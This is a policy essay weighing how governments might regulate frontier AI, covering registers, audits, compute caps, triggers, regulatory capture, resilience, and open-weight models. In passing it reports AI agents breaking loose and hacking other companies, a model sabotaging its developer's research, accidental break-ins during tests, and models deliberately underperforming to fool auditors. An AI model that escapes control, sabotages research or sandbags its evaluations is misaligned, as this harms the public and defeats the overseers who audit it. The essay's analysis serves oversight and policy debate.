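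Public disclosure was also slow in 2026. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), a review of the year since the book of the same name, AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May and hacking other companies in July. OpenAI gave no public account until the end of July, and in August people learned that the incidents were worse than it had first implied. The company may have told officials sooner in confidence.

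This is a good reason to shorten the sequence, but a weaker reason to reverse it. A legislature that can't pass an audit law in two years will probably struggle to pass a ban in one. In an emergency, a government is more likely to use a power it already has, as the Commerce Department did in June, than to create a new one, so it matters which powers legislators have granted beforehand.

A government that acts hastily may also set its limit at the wrong level. The MIRI researchers admit that nobody knows how much training produces particularly dangerous abilities, so they chose a low cap. A cap at the size of GPT-4, the level under discussion in 2023, would have blocked the much more useful models that people now rely on at work, and voters would have seen no disaster to justify it. If a limit looks foolish after three years, it could discredit later attempts to set one.

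If the danger is extinction, setting a cap too low still seems better than setting it too high, because people can raise it later. This is much less clear for cyberattacks, which a country can usually survive and learn from.

### Approval for systems nobody understands

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI companies are building software they don't understand, using methods closer to alchemy than science, as Albergotti (2025) reports in *Researchers give doomsday warning about building AI too fast*. If so, an audit could do harm by making a poorly understood system look respectable. For example, a legislator may read that independent reviewers agreed with Anthropic's "low" risk rating but miss their doubts about the evidence.

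METR's reviews don't suggest that good auditors approve whatever they are given. The danger is that someone will reduce a long, doubtful review to a pass. A law could make this harder by requiring auditors to list the risks they couldn't rule out and forbidding companies to advertise an audit as a certificate of safety.

Hard limits can also create false confidence. A model trained just below a compute cap looks officially acceptable, even though better algorithms may have made it more capable than any model legislators had in mind when they set the cap. The objection about false confidence therefore applies to any rule that people mistake for proof of safety.

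### Bright lines and judgement

The AI Futures Project also expects its simpler rules to be harder to abuse than risk estimates. A compute limit applies to every frontier company, so a government can't easily use it to punish a company it dislikes. If an official takes a bribe to ignore a violation, the company's computing records may expose both the official and the company.

A numerical limit can still favor some companies over others. Suppose a law says that 70% of compute must serve outside customers. A company with a popular chatbot might comply easily, while a new laboratory with no customers would have to leave most of its chips idle. Officials would also have to decide who counts as an outside customer. A fixed limit shifts much of the discretion to legislators when they choose the number. Their choice is easier to watch because they make it in public and for every company at once.

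Bright lines are also blunt. A company could obey a compute limit while still running a model it had just caught sabotaging its research. Bright lines therefore suit a government that people don't trust or that has little expertise, and judgement becomes more attractive as assessors get better.

### Triggers set in advance

A mild law might use up the political will for a strict one. Most people who want strict limits assume instead that a mild law would make a strict one easier to pass. The AI Futures Project thinks that slowing AI early would set a precedent and teach officials how to do it. MIRI's researchers expect each stage of their path to reinforce the next, and note that arms control agreements have historically developed in stages. So far, the American states provide only weak evidence against this view.

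Even if political will doesn't fade, holding separate votes is risky. If registration, audits and limits each need a vote with a 70% chance of success, and each vote happens only if the previous one succeeded, the limits have only a 34% chance of passing. A single law containing all three would be more likely to deliver limits if its chance of passing was above 34%. But if that law failed, the country would have no register, whereas separate votes would produce one 70% of the time.

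A trigger can make the combined law easier to pass. For example, the law could ban all developers from starting training runs above 10²⁶ FLOP for six months if any developer's model breaks into a real network without human help. Legislators who doubt that a model will do this lose little by voting for the trigger. MIRI's list of steps that governments could take today includes researching such trigger points and planning how to respond to AI milestones before anyone reaches them.

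In the cost model used earlier, where the government acted on only 80% of the warnings, a trigger that always worked would reduce the average loss from 10.6 to 8.0. Real triggers would be less reliable. If the example had been law in the summer of 2026, lawyers could have argued for weeks over whether Anthropic's accidental break-ins counted. Opponents would have called the halt an overreaction to a misconfigured test, and the legislature could have repealed the law.

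Geoffrey Irving, chief scientist of the research organisation Resolution, raises a similar problem with companies' promises to pause under certain conditions. Such a promise seems easier to get than an immediate pause, but Irving (2026) points out in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses* that keeping it requires the company to act later on ambiguous evidence, which companies rarely do. Officials may not be much better at acting on such evidence.

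A trigger therefore works best if it depends on an event that leaves a record, and if someone other than the developer decides whether that event has happened. Legislators could also make the limit take effect on a fixed date unless an agency certified that developers had met certain conditions. Missing or unclear evidence would then lead to the limit instead of more delay.

### Compromises

A government could introduce a register and a very crude limit at the same time. *Slowing Down the Race to Superintelligence*, a blog post from August 2026, proposes that the United States and China limit how many gigawatts of new data centres they build. Inspectors would use three methods from nuclear non-proliferation: site declarations, materials accounting (here, for chips and memory) and visits at short notice. Data centres of this size are visible from space and give off a lot of heat.

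An H100 chip with its share of servers and cooling draws about 1.4 kilowatts, so a gigawatt can run about 700,000 of them. A site with 10,000 chips needs only 14 megawatts, and inspectors looking for gigawatt sites would probably miss it. The limit would also allow more capable models as chips and algorithms became more efficient. It could still slow the largest projects while officials built a better register. The post argues that companies would benefit too, because customers haven't yet absorbed what current models can do, but it says share prices would probably fall.

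Another compromise is to make a pause the default until developers meet a set of standards, as the Future of Life Institute proposed in 2023. Protesters in London have called for a halt until safety laws and democratic controls are in place, according to a photo caption in *Conceding AI Danger Raises, Not Reduces, Public Anxiety* (Gardels, 2026). A company can benefit when officials take years to write standards if development is legal in the meantime, but a default pause would give it a reason to want them finished quickly. It would probably also press for easy standards.

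Companies could also halt first and settle the details later. Häggström supports a strategy called SURA, for "stop unilaterally and raise awareness". The blogger Scott Alexander opposes making this the main strategy but still supports a global pause, as Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*. Irving defends a more limited version, in which one company stops its capability research, moves the staff to alignment and products, and resumes if nobody follows. The company can define the pause to fit its own teams and tighten the definition as others join. This avoids a long negotiation at the start, but outsiders would need a clearer definition to verify the pause.

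Pilot programs are the least demanding option. Members of the AI Futures Project all want to try a moderate slowdown immediately. They would have companies spend 5–20% of their compute on published safety research, which would be useful in itself and would reveal problems with the publication rules. The government could also test its methods for checking compute use without enforcing any limit, and vet auditors in advance.

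A company that volunteers for a pilot probably isn't trying to cheat, so the pilot may make enforcement look easier than it is. Officials could have a separate team hide forbidden training runs for the auditors to find. If the team hid 20 runs and the auditors found them all, officials could be 95% confident that the auditors would miss fewer than 14% of similar runs.

### The facts in dispute

Whether hard limits should come first depends heavily on how fast AI will improve and how hard it is to align. Williams (2026), in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct*, observes that each claim in the case for imminent superintelligence combines a view about AI's direction with one about speed and scale. Two people can agree that AI will take over much of AI research and still disagree by decades about when the consequences will follow.

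Experts disagree just as much about alignment. In a debate in August 2026, Yudkowsky said that aligning superintelligence was more or less beyond current human institutions. Irving, who used to work at Britain's AI Security Institute, signalled strong disagreement (*Transcript*, gustaf, 2026). The table shows roughly how the two questions combine.

| | Alignment takes a few years | Alignment takes decades |
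|---|---|---|
| Dangerous AI arrives within about three years | Slow down substantially now and build audits at the same time | Halt now, using whatever rule officials can enforce |
| Dangerous AI is at least ten years away | Start with procedures and add limits as evidence comes in | Start with the procedures that a later halt will need |

The third dispute is over what audits can detect. The AI Futures Project thinks auditors could probably catch models that deliberately underperform, for instance by having AI systems review all of a company's research for signs that the company trained its models to do so. METR is less confident in its own methods, and Cotra thinks it is hard to confidently bound the risk of losing control even for the next few months. If auditors can reliably detect danger, a government can wait for their warning before imposing a limit. Otherwise, a trigger based on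 test results may never go off, and the government would have to rely on limits it can check without understanding the model, such as a set number of chips or months.

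## Are even the first steps a mistake?

Other critics think governments are already doing too much. Some object even to audits, while others accept the early steps but distrust the people proposing them or the limits that might follow. The best-known opponent is David Sacks, who co-chairs President Trump's council of science and technology advisers. In September 2026 he suggested that keeping AI safe is the developers' job and that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*.

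### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when companies turn rules meant to protect the public to their own advantage. Sacks accused Amodei of seeking it with the November 2026 plan. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes Sacks's argument that the plan imposes "fixed costs that big labs can absorb" but the many small custom models inside businesses cannot. In August, Sacks had accused Amodei of wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that issue driving licences.

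If tests, audits and reports cost $5 million a year whatever a company's size, they take 0.6% of Northmere's $800 million revenue but half the revenue of a startup that earns $10 million. The startup may give up or sell itself to a larger company, leaving the remaining companies with less competition. Capture can also happen through technical standards. The largest developers know most about testing, so officials ask them for help, and they tend to recommend the methods they already use. If officials require those methods, a rival with a cheaper one that works just as well has to pay for the more expensive one.

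Size exemptions solve most of the cost problem. Anthropic's June framework exempts developers below its thresholds for compute and company size. If Congress kept those thresholds, small startups and small businesses that adapt a model for their own staff would pay nothing. Few companies would still be covered. For comparison, six signed the White House Accord, and the Future of Life Institute's reviewers graded nine in July. A company that wanted to burden small rivals would presumably have asked for much lower thresholds. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of trying to create a DMV*, adds that many industries thrive under safety regulation and that licensing doesn't necessarily lead to regulatory capture.

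But the exemptions may not last, because more efficient training will let small developers build models that only large ones can build today. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates already worry about smaller models, especially ones people can download and customise. Legislators may eventually have to choose between ignoring dangerous small models and imposing the costs Sacks warns about. Exemptions also don't help a mid-sized company like Northmere, which must follow standards its larger rivals helped to write. A public body could reduce that problem by writing the standards itself and accepting any method a developer shows to be equally good.

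Sacks also objects to companies agreeing among themselves to slow down. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that he told the companies to go ahead and slow down, but not to ask for a suspension of antitrust law "so you can form a cartel". Competitors who agree to release fewer models can charge more for the ones they sell, whatever their motives. This is a good reason for legislators to set any speed limit themselves instead of letting companies negotiate it, but it doesn't apply to registration.

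Sacks would rely on product liability and market pressure instead of official approval. Liability works badly when the damage exceeds what a company can pay. Suppose Northmere has assets of $2 billion and takes a 1% risk of causing $100 billion in damage. The expected damage is $1 billion, but Northmere's expected payment is at most $20 million, so its incentive to be careful is only 2% of what it should be. Sacks also objects to an approval process that supersedes product liability. This objection applies to Aguirre's plan, which rewards compliance with milder liability, but not to Amodei's, under which compliance would give a company no protection from liability. The European Union combines regulation with liability. It has the AI Act and extends strict product liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

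The capture objection is strongest against licences and detailed audit standards. A form that records a training run's size and location costs very little to file, so it would hardly protect anyone from competition.

### Who should write the rules?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the media scholar Dave Karpf (2026) wants more regulation than Sacks does, but doesn't want the heads of AI companies to design it. Karpf thinks an unregulated race for customers and investors would produce the worst outcomes, and believes Amodei's concern is sincere. But he argues that Amodei's proposals all benefit Anthropic and can be revised whenever they get in the company's way.

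The main example is Amodei's September plan for evaluators to work inside AI companies. Amodei compared them to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replies that bank supervisors are there because the government requires them and can impose heavy fines. Pay is another problem. Karpf has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000, and an evaluator doing similar work at the next desk for a fifth of that will eventually apply for one. If the evaluators earn as much as the staff, Karpf expects the money to come from people with a stake in Anthropic. Karpf compares the arrangement to Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed in 2001.

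Karpf would start with existing law. Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, has pointed out that the commission could do much more to hold AI companies liable for harm. Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks that regulation is necessary but that Anthropic and OpenAI shouldn't provide it.

Karpf wrote before Amodei asked Congress in November to make embedded evaluators compulsory. That requirement would give the evaluators legal force but wouldn't settle who pays them. Some parts of the November plan may not help Anthropic. A waiting period for the newest models restricts the leading developer most, although it also benefits that developer if its rivals have to slow down.

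Rules proposed by AI companies need close checking, and some have problems. Anthropic's draft bill, for example, would let developers pay their own evaluators. But people outside the industry have proposed similar first steps. *A Playbook for AI Policy*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a think tank that usually favours free markets, supports mandatory incident reporting and oversight of training for only the strongest models. Karpf's objection therefore counts against voluntary audits on a company's own terms, but not against registration or publicly run audits. It is also an argument for stronger enforcement.

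Good rules may still suffer if their sponsor is unpopular. *Washington's message to AI execs* (Curi, 2026) reported in October that Washington was losing patience with AI leaders, and *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) describes a "chilly reception" for Amodei's proposals outside Anthropic.

### Regulating uses and building resilience

Other critics think graduated schemes regulate the wrong thing. *Why Context, Not Compute, is the Key to AI Governance* (Frazier and Reddie, 2025) argues for focusing on how people use a model, not how much compute went into it. It compares heavy pickup trucks that careful drivers take through a city at 10 mph with small Fiats that teenagers drive at 90. The Fiats are more dangerous, and a small model in a hospital may likewise do more harm than a huge one in a laboratory.

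Frazier and Reddie accept disclosure and audits but would change what developers disclose and what auditors check. Developers would disclose what their training data covers, where it came from, how biased the model is and how recent the data is. An industry body or a government centre could then rate the model for particular uses, much as the video game industry rates games by age, and auditors would check the ratings. Frazier and Reddie would keep compute thresholds as one trigger for closer scrutiny.

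Regulating AI by its use works better for medical advice or lending than for the security threats that graduated schemes address. A criminal who wants to make a weapon won't declare that use, and a model that works very well for its intended purpose can also be good at hacking. Rules about use in hospitals and banks would also not have covered Anthropic's break-ins, which happened during the company's own tests.

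Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, take advanced AI more seriously than most critics of regulation do. They call it transformative and expect it to keep improving quickly, but they think the timing of its effects on society will depend more on how fast people and organisations change. They criticise both AI executives who ignore this and opponents who rely mainly on slowing AI's progress. They want many defences at once, with resilience as the priority.

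In May, Kapoor and Narayanan had described resilience as the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. Governments could strengthen resilience to cyberattacks by paying people who find flaws and helping schools, hospitals and power grids test their own defences. They could guard against biological attacks by screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures work whichever model an attacker uses, whereas a limit on developers depends on a single chokepoint that could disappear if a breakthrough makes training cheaper.

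Kapoor and Narayanan's main precedent is software that automatically searches for security flaws. For years, such tools have found flaws on a scale no human could match, and anyone could download them. Defenders used them too, with better access to their own systems than attackers had, and security improved. Kapoor and Narayanan admit that earlier transitions were painful, with teenagers taking down major websites, and that AI may again upset the balance between attackers and defenders.

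Repairs are a weak point in this defence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* cites a review of Anthropic's public ledger of flaws that its AI has found. The review counted 217 flaws marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that the company had reported to the software's maintainers. Kapoor and Narayanan recognise that an attacker doesn't have to wait for hospitals to reorganise their computer departments.

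Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor don't oppose the first steps. They say both sides support transparency requirements, audits and legal protection for safety researchers, and complain that the federal government hasn't acted on any of them. They also think testing models before release could help by giving defenders time to prepare. Their earlier essay *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, made reducing uncertainty a first-rate goal of policy, and disclosure serves much the same purpose.

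They resist "extraordinary" measures, which they identify by three features. Such a measure restricts activity before anyone has shown that harm will follow, burdens people who aren't directly responsible for the harm, and bypasses normal lawmaking. The Commerce Department's June directive arguably had all three features. A compute cap passed by Congress would have the first two, and a registration law would have at most a mild version of one.

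A Hoover Institution paper supports and opposes nearly the same measures. It argues that limits on AI are hard to verify, that countries will comply when it suits them, and that AI's benefits make restraint unpopular. It therefore recommends resilience, along with some transparency and accountability for whoever leads the field.

Resilience may be less neglected than Kapoor and colleagues suggest. The OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to what it calls societal resilience (Woollaston, 2026, *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*). But one foundation's commitment doesn't by itself make infrastructure resilient, and Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) warn in *Load-Bearing* that American infrastructure is adopting AI faster than anyone can safeguard it. Resilience would also do little against the kind of AI takeover that MIRI fears, so how far it can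 replace hard limits depends on how likely such a takeover is.

### From a register to a ban

A government that knows who trains large models, and where, can more easily stop the training. Supporters of graduated regulation consider this an advantage. Winter and Bullock list reporting and transparency duties among the steps that would build governments' ability to regulate without creating significant barriers to innovation. Critics fear that officials will use any ability they have.

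Kapoor and Narayanan describe a slippery slope that starts at a later step, with attempts to stop dangerous capabilities from spreading. They argue that rivals catch up within months, so officials would have to license new models, then restrict models that anyone can download, and perhaps limit where researchers may travel. They ask supporters of such measures where they would stop.

The history they cite is mixed. In the 1990s, the American government restricted exports of encryption software, proposed requiring a way around the encryption, and investigated a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and executive action eventually rolled back the restrictions. After the Oklahoma City bombing in 1995, the first draft of a Senate bill would have criminalised all bomb-making instructions on the internet, but the final law covered only people who knowingly helped a crime. Both times,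 officials started with a strict rule and retreated. But terrorist attacks with dynamite led to a lasting expansion of surveillance. None of these cases began with a register, so they are weak evidence about where registration leads.

Drug regulation comes closer to the escalation critics describe. A 1906 American law dealt mainly with impure products and false labels. In 1938, after a medicine made with a poisonous solvent had killed about 100 people, Congress required companies to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug. In 1962, after the thalidomide disaster, it also required proof that drugs work. The move from labels to licences took 56 years and came in response to disasters, and few people today would reverse it.

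Firearms are a more direct test. New York City began registering rifles and shotguns in 1967, and in 1991 it used those records to help enforce a new ban on some of them. Canada abolished its register of ordinary rifles and shotguns in 2012, and in 2020 it banned about 1,500 models of firearm even though it no longer had records of who owned many of them. A register clearly makes a ban easier to enforce, but these two cases don't show that it makes a ban more likely.

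So far, there is little evidence that early steps in AI regulation lead to stricter ones. Biden's reporting rule ended without leading to anything stricter, and the Commerce Department did not need a register to take Fable offline.

The worry is much more serious when governments monitor what computers are doing instead of recording where they are. In *AI 2040*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, the United States and China agree to watch nearly all large-scale AI computing. A critique, *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, points out that the plan's taps on optical cables would give governments physical access to almost everything people ask an AI. The plan fully guarantees privacy only for computing equal to 100,000 H100 chips worldwide, and allows the equivalent of up to 100 billion chips with no guarantee. A government could also withdraw the privacy guarantee while leaving the taps in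 place.

In a reply below the critique, one of the plan's creators accepts that governments could switch to a more authoritarian version, but argues that the same is true of the alternatives. The creator also says the plan would still work with much more private computing.

The escalation objection applies mainly to the intrusive monitoring that a strict cap or treaty may need, and much less to a register of chips and training runs. A legislature could reassure critics by limiting what officials may do with the register and by requiring a new vote before any ban. But that law wouldn't fully satisfy supporters of early limits, who want triggers that impose limits automatically, without a later vote.

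### Blocking a company for the wrong reason

A government that can block dangerous models may also block a company it dislikes. An official finding of risk has already become part of a political dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic. Anthropic wanted assurances that the military wouldn't use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused to accept any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

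Courts disagreed about whether this was legal. In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On 25 September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two to one. The law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer explains in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* that the majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk. In October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, and the ruling still stood in mid-November.

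Because the two designations rested on different laws, the rulings don't strictly contradict each other. Together they suggest that a company's protection depends heavily on which law officials choose and how far judges defer to them on national security. The majority's reasoning could also apply to nearly every developer, since nearly all of them can influence their own models, so officials could apply the label to one company and spare the others.

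The government did not need an AI licensing law to do any of this. Refusing to create a blocking power would therefore not have protected Anthropic, though creating one would give officials another option. The proposals differ in how well they guard against misuse.

| Measure | Who decides | Protection for the company | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2026 export controls | Commerce Department | No published reasons or standard | Outsiders can't tell whether the danger was real |
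| Senate draft | The government | The company can sue afterwards | A safe model stays blocked during the case |
| Anthropic's draft | A federal judge | The government must persuade the judge first | A dangerous model can stay on sale during the case |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Published duties and a maximum fine | The Commission judges the risk case by case |
| AI Futures Project's compute shares | Legislators, for all frontier companies | The same numbers apply to everyone | The numbers can still favour some business models |

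If Northmere sells only one model, a six-month block costs it about $400 million in revenue even if it eventually wins. One compromise would let officials block a model immediately but make the block expire after, say, 30 days unless a judge extended it. Officials could then act in an emergency, and a block based on a weak case would do limited damage.

Even Anthropic's draft might not have prevented the Pentagon's action. The draft restricts who may suspend a model, but a supply-chain designation leaves the model on sale and discourages customers from buying it.

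This objection is strong against discretionary blocks and licences but much weaker against registration or fixed limits. Audits fall in between, because officials could harass a company with repeated inspections. Assigning auditors at random and publishing the inspection schedule would make that harder.

### Open-weight models and small developers

The developer of an open-weight model publishes the model's weights, so anyone can download, run and change it. Some of these developers are large. *Patience on AI* reports that Meta released an open-weight model with 816 billion parameters in October 2026 (Patience, 2026). Even if the model uses only a tenth of its parameters for each token, training it on about 20 trillion tokens would take 10²⁵ FLOP. Meta would probably have to comply with Anthropic's June framework like any other large developer.

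Registration affects open and closed models in almost the same way, since the developer files the same details about its training run. Audits are harder for open models to pass. A company that keeps its weights private can pass partly because it screens dangerous requests and bans abusive users. Once the weights are public, anyone can remove the safeguards, so an auditor has to test what the model can do without them. An open model could fail an audit that an equally capable closed model passes.

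The difference is reasonable if an open model could help someone cause a catastrophe, because nobody can recall it after release. The audit has to come before release, since a power to block the model afterwards is nearly useless. Incident reporting also works less well because the developer can't see what most users are doing. But outside researchers can study an open model without asking its developer for access, which reduces the dependence on developers that troubles METR's critics.

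Size exemptions may spare a small company that adapts someone else's model any direct cost, but they can't ensure that the developer keeps publishing its models. Suppose a startup that falls below every size threshold uses Meta's weights to build an assistant for dentists. If Meta decided that an audit made publication too much trouble, the startup would have to rent a closed model or use an open one from another country.

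A licence would have a larger effect than an audit, and a ban on open weights would have the largest effect of the three. The scenario *AI 2040* includes a ban on further advanced open-weight models, though according to a reply to a critic, the plan would still work OK without one. Kapoor and Narayanan doubt that such restrictions can keep capabilities from attackers for more than a few months.

Small developers may also have bigger problems than safety rules. Ali notes in *Normal Policy Tools for a Normal Technology* that Amazon, Microsoft and Google control about two-thirds of cloud computing and can give favoured customers better access to chips. Ali would apply long-standing utility rules, such as a ban on discriminating between customers. States and Congress regulated railway prices when railways carried 90% of America's coal. Such rules could help the dental startup get chips at a fair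 price, whether or not the government also audits Meta.
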